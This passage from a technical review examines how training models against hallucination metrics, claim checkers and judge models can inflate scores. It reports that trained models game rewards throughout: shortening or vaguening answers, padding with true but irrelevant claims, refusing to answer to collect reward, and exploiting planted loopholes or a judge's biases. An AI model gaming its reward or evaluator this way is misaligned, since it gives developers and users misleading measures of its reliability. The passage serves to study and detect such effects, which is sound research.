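Several other results show that a model can invent fewer objects without mentioning fewer real ones. In the comparison by Compagnoni and colleagues, a preference method called MFPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRi on AMBER to 4.1 percent while raising its coverage from 51.7 to 55.7 percent. CHAIR-DPO reduced CHAIRi further, to 3.0 percent, but lost coverage. Most of the reduction was therefore possible without that loss, which weakens the team's claim that CHAIR-DPO balances CHAIRi and coverage well.

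How the pairs are built may matter as much as the metric. Amirloo and colleagues also trained on POVID, a data set whose rejected answers are copies of good answers with mistakes added by GPT-4V. The two answers in a pair are similar in length and detail, so neither has the advantage of being shorter. Recall rose from 68.1 to 73.5 percent and the MMHal-Bench score from 2.75 to 3.07, although helpfulness fell by about two points.

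Training on CHAIR itself doesn't always reduce coverage either. In *Octopus*, Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left LLaVA-1.5-7B's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on that chooses, for each word the model produces, one of three existing techniques for reducing hallucination, or none. For each photograph, they generated ten captions with random sequences of choices, sorted them by CHAIR into preferred and rejected ones, and trained the add-on with a form of DPO. They then repeated the experiment with other scores in place of CHAIR. The table gives their AMBER results in percent.

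| Training signal | CHAIRi | Coverage | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.0 | 44.5 | 31.0 |
| Random choices, no training | 6.9 | 46.2 | 26.1 |
| CHAIR | 4.8 | 49.2 | 23.4 |
| Coverage | 5.4 | 50.1 | 26.1 |
| Average of CHAIR and coverage | 5.0 | 49.8 | 23.0 |

Training the add-on on CHAIR raised coverage by 4.7 points, whereas CHAIR-DPO lowered it. This is probably because the add-on can only choose among a few techniques that already tended to raise coverage, and can't teach the model to write short or vague captions. One of those techniques, M3ID, reached a CHAIRi of 6.0 percent and coverage of 48.9 percent by itself.

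The choice of training signal mattered surprisingly little. An add-on trained only to increase coverage still brought CHAIRi down to 5.4 percent. Compared with training on CHAIR alone, training on the average of the two scores improved coverage by 0.6 points and worsened CHAIRi by 0.2 points, and slightly fewer captions contained an error. This modestly supports rewarding both at once. The support should be stronger when training changes the whole model, because the model then has more ways to improve one score while worsening the other.

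Suo and colleagues' figures aren't directly comparable with those for CHAIR-DPO. Both teams tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on AMBER, but its coverage before any intervention was 44.5 percent in one study and 51.7 percent in the other. That gap is larger than the drop in coverage from CHAIR-DPO, so changes in coverage are meaningful only within a single study.

### Methods chosen for their POPE scores

A benchmark can shape methods that never train on it, because researchers keep and publish the ones that score well. Contrastive decoding is an example. In its best-known form, VCD, the model predicts the next word twice, once from the photograph and once from a copy blurred with random noise. The noisy copy should make the model guess, so VCD subtracts part of the second prediction from the first. VCD became popular largely because of its results on POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects.

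Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found a simpler explanation for those results. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was given the noisy image, it answered "no" more often rather than inventing more objects. Subtracting those predictions therefore pushed the final answers towards "yes". This helped because the model had been answering "yes" only 39 percent of the time, while "yes" is the correct answer to half of POPE's questions.

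To test the explanation, they tried two adjustments that have nothing to do with looking at the picture. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two options are almost equally likely. These are the results on POPE's random MSCOCO set:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87.1% | 39.2% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% |
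| SID, another contrastive method | 87.9% | 42.4% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% |
| Close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% |

Changing the answers in close calls beat both contrastive methods. The added prompt helped less than VCD here but more than VCD on a larger LLaVA model. On an adversarial set from GQA, another collection of photographs, the original model already answered "yes" too often. VCD raised its share of "yes" answers from 54.0 to 63.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent. POPE's label errors may also have inflated these methods' scores, since Neuhaus and Hein found that most of the wrong labels were "yes".

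A second effect appears when a model draws its answers at random according to their probabilities. A model that gives "no" a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent will answer "yes" about one time in eleven. Contrastive methods include a rule that drops any option much less likely than the best one, so in this example the model always answers "no". On the adversarial GQA set, this rule alone raised accuracy from 75.1 to 76.3 percent, compared with 76.4 percent for the full VCD method. On the random set, the rule accounted for a little over half of VCD's gain, so the team's claim that it explains nearly all of the improvement is too strong.

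Equal accuracy doesn't prove that VCD works the same way as a biased prompt. The caption results are better evidence, because a bias towards "yes" can't improve them. With VCD, CHAIRs rose from 21.6 to 25.4 percent and CHAIRi from 7.2 to 8.1 percent. Sandhu and colleagues and Alvi and colleagues also found a higher CHAIRi with VCD, in studies that compared it with their own methods. Suo and colleagues found the opposite on AMBER, where CHAIRi fell from 8.0 to 6.7 percent, so VCD may help under some settings, though its POPE scores don't establish this.

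Yin and colleagues recommend reporting how many correct answers a method turns into wrong ones. A method that improves a model's visual recognition should mostly fix mistakes, while one that only shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" answers will also make many correct answers wrong.

### Training models to point at objects

Another popular idea is that a model will hallucinate fewer objects if it learns to locate the objects in an image. Developers add training tasks called grounding objectives. In one, the model is given a description such as "the dog on the left" and outputs the coordinates of a box around the dog. In another, it writes captions with a box for each object it mentions. Earlier claims that these tasks reduce hallucination were based mostly on question-answering tests.

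*Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) compares otherwise identical models trained with and without these tasks, using three different language models as the base. It tests them on POPE and on free captions, scored with a version of CHAIR and with FaithScore, a claim checker for images. The tests also include photographs from Objects365, which has 365 object classes and was not in the training data.

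The models learned to locate objects. After training on both grounding tasks, the version built on the language model Vicuna placed 73.7 percent of its boxes correctly on one test, up from 61.9 percent with the first task alone. But it didn't become clearly more faithful. Compared with a version trained without grounding tasks, its CHAIRi went from 3.7 to 3.6 percent on MSCOCO and from 12.4 to 12.6 percent on Objects365. Its FaithScore, where higher is better, stayed at 92 on MSCOCO and rose from 88.8 to 90.2 on Objects365. The other models showed similarly small changes in both directions. The null result is more convincing because two different kinds of metric showed it, although the team warns that grounding might help with more training than it could run.

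Results on POPE were mixed and could mislead. With Llama-3 as the base model, the first grounding task raised accuracy on the adversarial MSCOCO questions from 75.8 to 79.9 percent but lowered it on the random questions from 86.9 to 84.1 percent. A model that had become more likely to answer "no" would produce this pattern, because it would reject more of the plausible but absent objects and also deny more of the real ones. The study doesn't report the share of "yes" answers, so this explanation is a guess.

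Geigle and colleagues also asked the trained models to include boxes in their captions. This reduced CHAIRi on Objects365 by up to 2.4 points, but coverage fell by 2 to 4 points from an already low 25 to 29 percent. A box doesn't guarantee that the object exists. One model described a woman who wasn't in the picture and drew a box around her.

### Unlisted objects and newer models

The studies of training on CHAIR leave open whether models learn to invent unlisted objects in place of listed ones. Neither Compagnoni and colleagues nor Suo and colleagues count false objects that are outside their benchmarks' lists. AMBER's list goes some way beyond MSCOCO's 80 classes, so its results make it unlikely that CHAIR-DPO simply replaced every invented object from those classes with one from outside them. A smaller shift of that kind is still possible.

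Geigle and colleagues have already built a suitable test, although they didn't use it on models trained with CHAIR. They wrote one set of POPE questions about the 80 MSCOCO classes and another about the 285 Objects365 classes that MSCOCO lacks. If CHAIR training improved a model's answers only on the first set, the model would have learned about the listed objects rather than how to look at images in general. The model should also be tested on both sets before training, because it may already do better on one than the other. The Llama-3 version without grounding tasks scored 65.6 percent on adversarial questions about MSCOCO classes and 58.2 percent on adversarial questions about the other classes. Captions would still need a separate test.

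The evidence also comes from small, old models. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a new preference method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B. Alvi and colleagues used two LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters. None of the studies described here trains or tests a current frontier model.

The effects probably won't be as large on newer models. In the tests by Alvi and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a CHAIRs score of 30.0 percent before any intervention, compared with 53.0 percent for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. EGDR lowered the score by 5.5 points on the newer model and 24 points on the older one. A model that seldom invents listed objects would also provide less training signal for CHAIR-DPO. More of its response pairs would tie at zero, and the detector's mistakes would determine the preferred response in a larger share of the remaining pairs.

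## What happens when models are trained against claim checkers and judges

Rewards based on claim checkers and judge models cover more kinds of error than an object list does, but the checker's or judge's mistakes also affect training. Most of the experiments use only text, and most reward factuality, though the earliest work rewarded faithfulness in summaries.

### Entailment rewards for summaries

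The 2021 survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* describes a 2018 summariser that used an entailment score as its reward. A model can easily exploit this kind of reward by copying, since a sentence taken verbatim from the article gets a perfect score.

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) started with an 11-billion-parameter model that wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They trained it with a reward that combined the log-probability an entailment classifier assigned to "entailed" with a KL penalty of weight α. Human raters judged whether 100 summaries from each version of the model were faithful to the article, answering "no" if a summary departed from it even slightly. The two trained versions differed in both α and sampling settings, so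 α may not be the only cause of differences in their results.

| Measure | Before | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the reward's classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Fully supported, according to human raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient, according to human raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Summary words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
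| Density (roughly, the length of copied runs) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With the weaker penalty, the classifier's score rose by 31 points and the human score by 29, so there was hardly any score inflation. But the classifier's score of 94.7 percent still overstated the share of faithful summaries by almost 40 points.

The model relied more on leaving things out than on copying. It used more words from the article, but the density figure suggests that it seldom copied whole phrases. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail such as a place or a reason, and in 13 it had made a detail vaguer, for instance by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". Raters didn't seem to mind, since they found the shorter summaries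 more salient. But a model with only 220 million parameters left out much more, and its summaries shrank to about half the length of the reference summaries.

The classifier failed to detect most of the errors that remained after training. Raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the version with the weaker penalty, and 28 of these had a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called a man an ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so more training on the same reward would not remove them. It probably relied on its own knowledge, like the checker that accepts the claim that the Nile crosses Egypt.

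### A reward with three parts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering questions that call for long, factual answers. After a round of supervised training, they used a version of GRPO with a reward based on VeriScore, the claim checker that searches the web for evidence. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the reward is:

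S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × w

The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1.

The third term addresses a problem seen in early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it contained almost no information about him.

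To see what each term does, Chen and colleagues trained separate models with different term weights. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
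| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims but lowered the answers' win rate with GPT-4o as the judge. Adding the detail term improved both precision and detail, as measured by VeriScore, but the win rate fell further, to 36.9 percent. The team read the answers and found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Precision and detail both count every supported claim, relevant or not, so both can rise while the answers become less relevant.

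The relevance term restored the win rate but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much reward as ten points of precision, so the model loses a lot of reward by drifting off the subject. The result is sensitive to the weights, though, and the win rate dropped below 50 percent again when the team raised the weight on detail to 0.1.

With precision as the only reward, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 in this ablation, even though the paper warns that such a reward makes answers shorter and less detailed, because one safe fact scores as well as 50. The increase during reinforcement learning was probably larger, since the supervised stage had first cut supported claims to 17.5. The 1 added to the formula's denominator partly explains the rise. It keeps very short answers from getting full marks, because a single true claim scores 1/2 while 50 true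 claims score 50/51. That effect fades quickly, since 30 true claims already score 30/31. A developer who used plain precision, without the added 1, might well see answers shrink as the paper warns.

Matching the lengths of training pairs didn't prevent the loss of quality. Chen and colleagues also used DPO to train a model on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within 10 percent of each other in length. Its precision reached 67.8 percent, almost the same as with the relevance reward, but its win rate was only 37.8 percent.

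The final scores are partly independent of the reward. During training, Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims, and the original 8-billion-parameter model judged relevance. For the final evaluation, the team used the smaller models that come with VeriScore, and GPT-4o as the judge. Changing models guards against the quirks of any one model, but the evaluation is closer to a parallel form than to an audit test, because both versions of VeriScore accept true statements about immigration law. The win rate did expose the problem, though it depends on a judge with the usual biases. The team did no human validation because of the cost, which earlier work put at about $4 per answer.

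### Five methods on one benchmark

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. FLAME and FactAlign learn from stored answers. FLAME uses DPO on answers ranked by precision, and FactAlign uses answers and sentences marked as good or bad. KnowRL and FAITH use reinforcement learning on short questions with known answers, and both give some credit for refusing to answer.

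None of the five papers' results reproduced in full. In the reproduction, FLAME improved factuality as reported, but its win rate on general instructions was 37.7 percent instead of the published 51.2 percent, so the claim that it improves factuality without reducing helpfulness did not hold up. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points higher on F1@100 than the model it was trained from, but when the reproduction team did the training themselves, without part of the original data, the score fell by 2.6 points.

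Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods and tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts for long answers. These are the VeriScore results for 490 biographies. The last two columns are scores after a language model removed claims irrelevant to the prompt.

| Method | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered |
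|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

No method substantially improved results on any of the four tests. The only significant gains were in FAITH's filtered precision and FactGRPO's filtered F1. The F1 gain was 0.017, and it disappeared when the team changed K from 20 to 23.

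FAITH has the highest precision because its answers are extremely short. Its biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the original model. The supervised stage had already cut the answers to three words by training on short target answers, and reinforcement learning didn't change their length, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. On the other set of long-answer prompts, most of FAITH's replies contained no claims. The team scored these as zero, which gave a precision of 0.101. Leaving them out would have given 0.781, the best result of any method.

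KnowRL's published improvement comes from a different rule about missing answers, which leaves refusals out of the total when calculating accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. When Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 of these questions, accuracy rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, in line with the published gain, but refusals rose from 10 to 93 percent. Before training, the model answered 449 questions and got nine right. Afterwards, it answered 35 and got two right.

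KnowRL's reward can encourage refusal. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. A model with probability p of being right expects 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, points from answering, so refusing earns more whenever p is below 2/3. Whether the model learns to refuse depends on the training settings. With the published learning rate and a supervised stage first, the team's model refused 0.2 percent of questions by the end of training, while four other runs ended at 97 to 100 percent.

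FactGRPO's reward has the weakness that the Leon Wildes answer showed. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one version of the model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China. Both answers come from a run without the relevance term, but the reward also rose with the number of irrelevant claims in a second run that included it. The term adds at most 0.1, too little to offset a high factuality score.

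The reward clearly credits true but irrelevant claims, but there is less evidence that it taught the model to make them. About 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, which is at the low end for methods that write long answers. Filtering them out lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for FactGRPO and 7 for the original model. On the other set of prompts, it lowered precision by 15 points for FactGRPO and 13 for the original model. The ablation by Chen and colleagues, which used much longer training, is better evidence that models learn to exploit this weakness.

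The disappointing results on the common benchmark need similar care, because several methods hardly raised their own rewards and so can't show what happens when those rewards go up. FactGRPO's average reward went from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. When the team scored every model's answers with every method's reward, adjusting for length where needed, the original model scored higher than FLAME's model on FLAME's reward.

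Amatya and colleagues also trained FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about 11 percent of the published number, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, compared with a published rise from 25.9 to 47.1 percent. They say this tests a tenth of the training budget and not the method. Every common-benchmark result comes from a single training run on one 8-billion-parameter model.

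Whether training on a VeriScore reward raises VeriScore's F1 may depend on the model. In *Only Say What You Know*, another team trained several models on this reward as a baseline for their own method. F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Amatya and colleagues used, but fell slightly on Qwen3-4B, from 60.6 to 59.9, and on Qwen3-8B, from 65.6 to 65.2. F1 doesn't measure whether the answers became more relevant.

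### An audit of VeriScore

Amatya and colleagues also checked how much the scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with training.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Extract claims from the same answers again | Identical lists for fewer than half of the answers |
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on other prompts |
| Use the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results | Precision falls by about 20 points, and the ranking changes |
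| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The original model's F1 on biographies falls from 0.442 to 0.331 |
| Replace GPT-4o with an open model as judge of short answers | Up to a third of the labels change on one set of questions |

The filtering figures exclude FAITH, which has almost nothing to filter. For the five models that write full biographies, unfiltered precision ranged only from 0.281 to 0.351, and without KnowRL the range was just over a point. Most of these choices therefore changed the scores more than training did.

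Whether a method seems to work can depend on the evidence used to check claims. FactGRPO's precision on biographies was slightly below the original model's when claims were checked against web results, but significantly above it when they were checked against Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles supported only about two fifths of the claims that web results supported. Neither source is obviously the right one, because the web covers more true facts about little-known people but may also repeat false ones.

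Changing the judge did less damage. The open model was more lenient, but its grades also showed that FactGRPO and FAITH had become much less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Under GPT-4o's grading, accuracy fell from 41.6 percent to 23.1 percent for FactGRPO and 17.0 percent for FAITH. The supervised stages caused nearly all of the drop, since accuracy was already 23.6 and 16.5 percent after them.

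Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They saw the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, and counted a claim as supported only if the evidence covered every part of it. They agreed on 78 percent of the claims, and VeriScore matched their label on 84 percent of those. The 84 percent figure slightly overstates VeriScore's accuracy because it excludes the claims the researchers disagreed on, which are the hardest.

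VeriScore's mistakes were mostly rejections of claims that the evidence supported. The annotators agreed with 97 percent of its acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections. If these rates hold for the original model's biographies, the evidence supports about 0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35, or 57 percent of the claims, instead of the reported 35 percent. The same correction would shrink the gap between the original model and KnowRL from 7 points to about 4. These estimates are rough because they assume that VeriScore's error rates are the same for every model and that the clear cases are typical.

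An overly strict checker does more harm as a training reward than as a way to compare models. In a comparison, it lowers every model's score, perhaps by similar amounts. In training, each wrongly rejected claim teaches the model to leave out something true, and the model may learn to stick to facts that are easy to confirm with a search engine.

The relevance filter is also too strict. The annotators agreed with its decision on 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed, so the drops in precision in the table overstate how much irrelevant material the answers contained. In the full sample, both annotators marked 24 of the 300 extracted "claims" as not being claims. Elsewhere, VeriScore counted bare song titles as supported claims and counted nearly identical statements about one woman's role as a community leader as separate claims. A model trained on the score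 could therefore raise it by writing lists and repeating itself.

### Other ways to reward factuality

Three other designs are meant to close particular shortcuts. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole answer a reward of 1 or 0. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for stating facts it has already learned. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to a checker's verdict when the verdict doesn't seem to depend on the evidence.

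| Reward | Shortcut it closes | Shortcut it leaves | How independent the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Hiding an error among true claims | Very short answers and refusals | A different claim checker, but tests of general ability helped decide when to stop |
| Knowledge consistency | Leaving out what the model knows | True but irrelevant extra claims | Checkers that search for evidence, which the reward doesn't do during training; no human labels |
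| Reliability-weighted | Claims the checker accepts without evidence | Made-up claims, which cost little | Separate short-question tests graded by GPT-4o; no count of claims and no coverage |

To compute the binary reward, a program retrieves web pages and a verifier model checks whether they contradict the answer. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. Adding nine true claims to a single false one leaves this reward at 0, whereas it would raise a precision reward from 0 to 0.9.

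On biographies, Qwen3-8B seems to have learned to leave out mainly incorrect claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's score on AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to general instructions, went from 54.7 to 53.9. When VeriScore was used as the reward instead, the score fell to 42.2. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that the model trained with VeriScore tended to write vague, high-level text, along with correct statements that didn't answer the question.

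The binary reward strongly favors short answers because, as with CHAIRs, every extra claim is another chance to make an error. In one test with a KL weight of 0.001, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Tripling the weight prevented this. Developers therefore need to find a KL penalty that keeps answers detailed, since the reward alone doesn't.

Refusals also earn full marks, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing. On PopQA, a question set with many obscure subjects, the trained model refused 55 percent of the time, and the share of wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy was about the same as before training (20.6 against 20.2 percent). Training had preserved the model's knowledge and made it more likely to say "I don't know" when it lacked an answer, which many users would want.

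A less obvious gap is that the verifier checks only for contradictions. The team collected the web pages by searching for an existing answer to each prompt, so a made-up detail about something that answer doesn't cover could easily pass. The final evaluation is somewhat reassuring because it used different models and counted every unsupported claim as an error. The share of unsupported claims, averaged over two sets of long answers, fell from 61.9 to 37.5 percent.

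The AlpacaEval comparison is less independent because tests of general ability helped to select the models. The team stopped training when any of those scores fell by more than 10 percent. The paper also doesn't explain why the VeriScore model dropped by 23 percent, well past that limit. In the baselines for *Only Say What You Know*, the binary reward did no better than VeriScore on factuality. Both reached about 68 on Llama-3.1-8B, and neither helped much on Qwen3-8B. That comparison didn't test general answer quality, where the binary reward is supposed to be better.

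Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried simpler alternatives. When a judge's rating of overall quality was the only reward, the share of unsupported claims in long answers rose slightly, from 61.9 to 65.4 percent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. Using a factuality rating on the same scale as the reward led the model to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off at 0.5 also hurt general quality, so the benefit of their own reward doesn't come just from having two possible scores.

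For the knowledge-consistency reward, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from the starting model, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant items, became a checklist. During training, the model earned points for covering the checklist and not contradicting it. A small truthfulness model, trained on the supported and refuted claims, scored all the claims in the answer without looking anything up.

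The checklist comes closer to rewarding coverage than F1@K does, because the model has to state particular facts and not just enough of them. But it covers only what the starting model could already say. The ablation on Qwen2.5-14B shows why the checklist is needed. The results are from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, except for the win rates, which are from another test, LongFact. "Recall" here is count-based.

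| Reward | Precision | Recall@32 | Win rate on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Both | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the highest precision, but a judge usually preferred the untrained model's answers. When the reward included both parts, precision rose without any loss of recall. The win rate of 94.6 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the opponent was a raw pretrained model given ten examples. On Factory, a harder set of questions, the win rate was 65.5 percent.

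The method still allows padding. The truthfulness model scores claims outside the checklist by whether they seem true, so the facts about immigration law would probably pass, though a length penalty and a small reward for general quality should limit them. The truthfulness model may also repeat the starting model's misconceptions where Wikipedia didn't correct them. Unlike the reward, the checkers that produced the final scores retrieve evidence, but they also credit irrelevant claims.

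FARCA tackles errors in the checker. In training, the model reasons about a question that comes with Wikipedia passages, and a verifier scores each claim in the reasoning from −1 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). The program then deletes the passage sentence most similar to the claim and scores the claim again. If the score changes by Δ, the verdict gets this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−((Δ − 0.16) ÷ 0.2))

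Suppose a verifier accepts from memory that the Nile crosses Egypt. Deleting a sentence from the passage doesn't change the score, so Δ is 0 and the weight is 0.31. If the verdict had depended on the deleted sentence, the score might drop from 0.8 to −0.8, and the weight would be almost 1. In a pilot study, Xie and colleagues compared the verdicts of three verifiers with human labels and found that verdicts with a larger Δ were more often correct.

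The formula gives little weight to made-up claims, a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. A made-up claim has no supporting sentence to delete, so its score is low before and after the deletion, and its weight is also about 0.31. If a properly supported claim scored 0.8 and a made-up one scored −0.8, the first would add 0.80 to the sum that is averaged to give the reward, while the second would subtract only 0.25. The method could also undervalue a true claim that two sentences support, because the program deletes only one of them.

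The measured benefit is small. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average over four tests of factual errors was 25.4 with the full method and 24.4 without the reliability weights, and Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs. The same model scored 63.2 percent on a mathematics test, ten points above ordinary GRPO on the same training data. They used standard reinforcement learning for the mathematics problems, with no factual reward, so a gain that large suggests something else may have differed between the runs.

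## Testing the score again after training

Many of the models described above scored better on the rewards they were trained on, but it was often unclear how much of the gain was real, because the researchers had not recorded caption length, coverage or human labels. A team can avoid this by choosing its measures before training and running all of them again afterwards.

### Four measures to fix in advance

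- The target metric, such as CHAIR or the hallucination rate that a judge reports.
- Faithfulness by another method. If the reward uses an object list, this could be a judge model that sees the photograph.
- Other constructs by the same method. An object list can also score coverage, and a judge can also grade grammar, which the training shouldn't affect.
- Human labels. Annotators read answers from before and after training in mixed order, without knowing which model wrote them.

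The result is a small multitrait-multimethod matrix of gains. Since the measures use different scales, the team needs to standardise each gain:

standardised gain = (score after − score before) ÷ standard deviation of the score across untrained models

The standard deviation for every measure should come from the same set of untrained models, because it depends on how much those models differ. If CHAIRi improves by 1.5 standard deviations and the judge's faithfulness score by 0.5, the judge's score shows only about a third of the gain. Some shortfall is normal, because noise widens the spread of an unreliable score. A measure with a reliability of 0.64 would show a true gain of 1 standard deviation as √0.64, or 0.8.

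The four gains should be reported separately, because a composite score can rise while one of its components falls. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model rewarded only for correct answers. During training, its rating for factual support fell by 0.43, but correctness, relevance and consistency improved, so the composite of five quality ratings rose from 3.42 to 3.65.

The team should also compare the gains at regular checkpoints. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted known tricks in a small model's fine-tuning data, then trained the model on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. Every ten steps, a separate program compared the model's answers with the correct ones, without affecting the reward. It counted a trick as exploited once wrong answers that used it and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points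 in two checks in a row. In several runs a second trick later replaced the first, so a test of the final model alone would have missed the first.

A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. In one pair of judges, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate judge in only one run.

### What each explanation predicts

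| Explanation | Target metric | Faithfulness by another method | Other constructs, same method | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Better | Better by a similar amount | Little change | Fewer errors, same coverage |
| Shorter output | Better | Better | Coverage falls | Fewer errors, lower coverage |
| False objects moved off the list | Better | Little change | Little change | As many errors, more of them unlisted |
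| Fooled judge | Better | Little change | The judge's other grades may rise too | As many errors, more of them missed by the judge |

Annotators who mark only errors can't tell whether faithfulness improved or the answers just got shorter, so they also need to record what each answer leaves out. The judge's other grades are weaker evidence of a real gain, because a more confident style might raise every grade, while a closing sentence that says the answer is accurate might raise only the faithfulness grade.

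Real results will often be mixtures. A model may invent fewer objects and also write less. Its score on the second method then improves by only part of the expected amount, and its coverage drops slightly. The length controls described below help separate the effect of fewer invented objects from the effect of shorter output.

Any of these patterns can appear by chance in a small sample. Suppose annotators label 200 answers from each model, and the share with a faithfulness error falls from 30 to 20 percent. If the two samples are independent, the 95 percent interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 18 points. Using the same inputs before and after training usually narrows this interval. Repeating the training with another random seed shows whether the gain is larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

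### When a judge's errors change

Comparing a judge's scores from before and after training assumes measurement invariance. In psychology, this means that people with the same level of an attribute have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Similarly, a hallucination judge must be as likely after training as before to catch an unfaithful answer and to wrongly flag a faithful one, even if the number of unfaithful answers changes.

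Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. If 30 percent of a model's answers are unfaithful, the judge will report:

apparent rate = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.275, or 27.5 percent

To get the true rate from the apparent one, we rearrange the equation:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. The correction remains valid when the true rate changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

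After training, the judge reports a rate of 14 percent. What this means depends on what has happened to the judge's errors:

| Judge after training | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | True rate |
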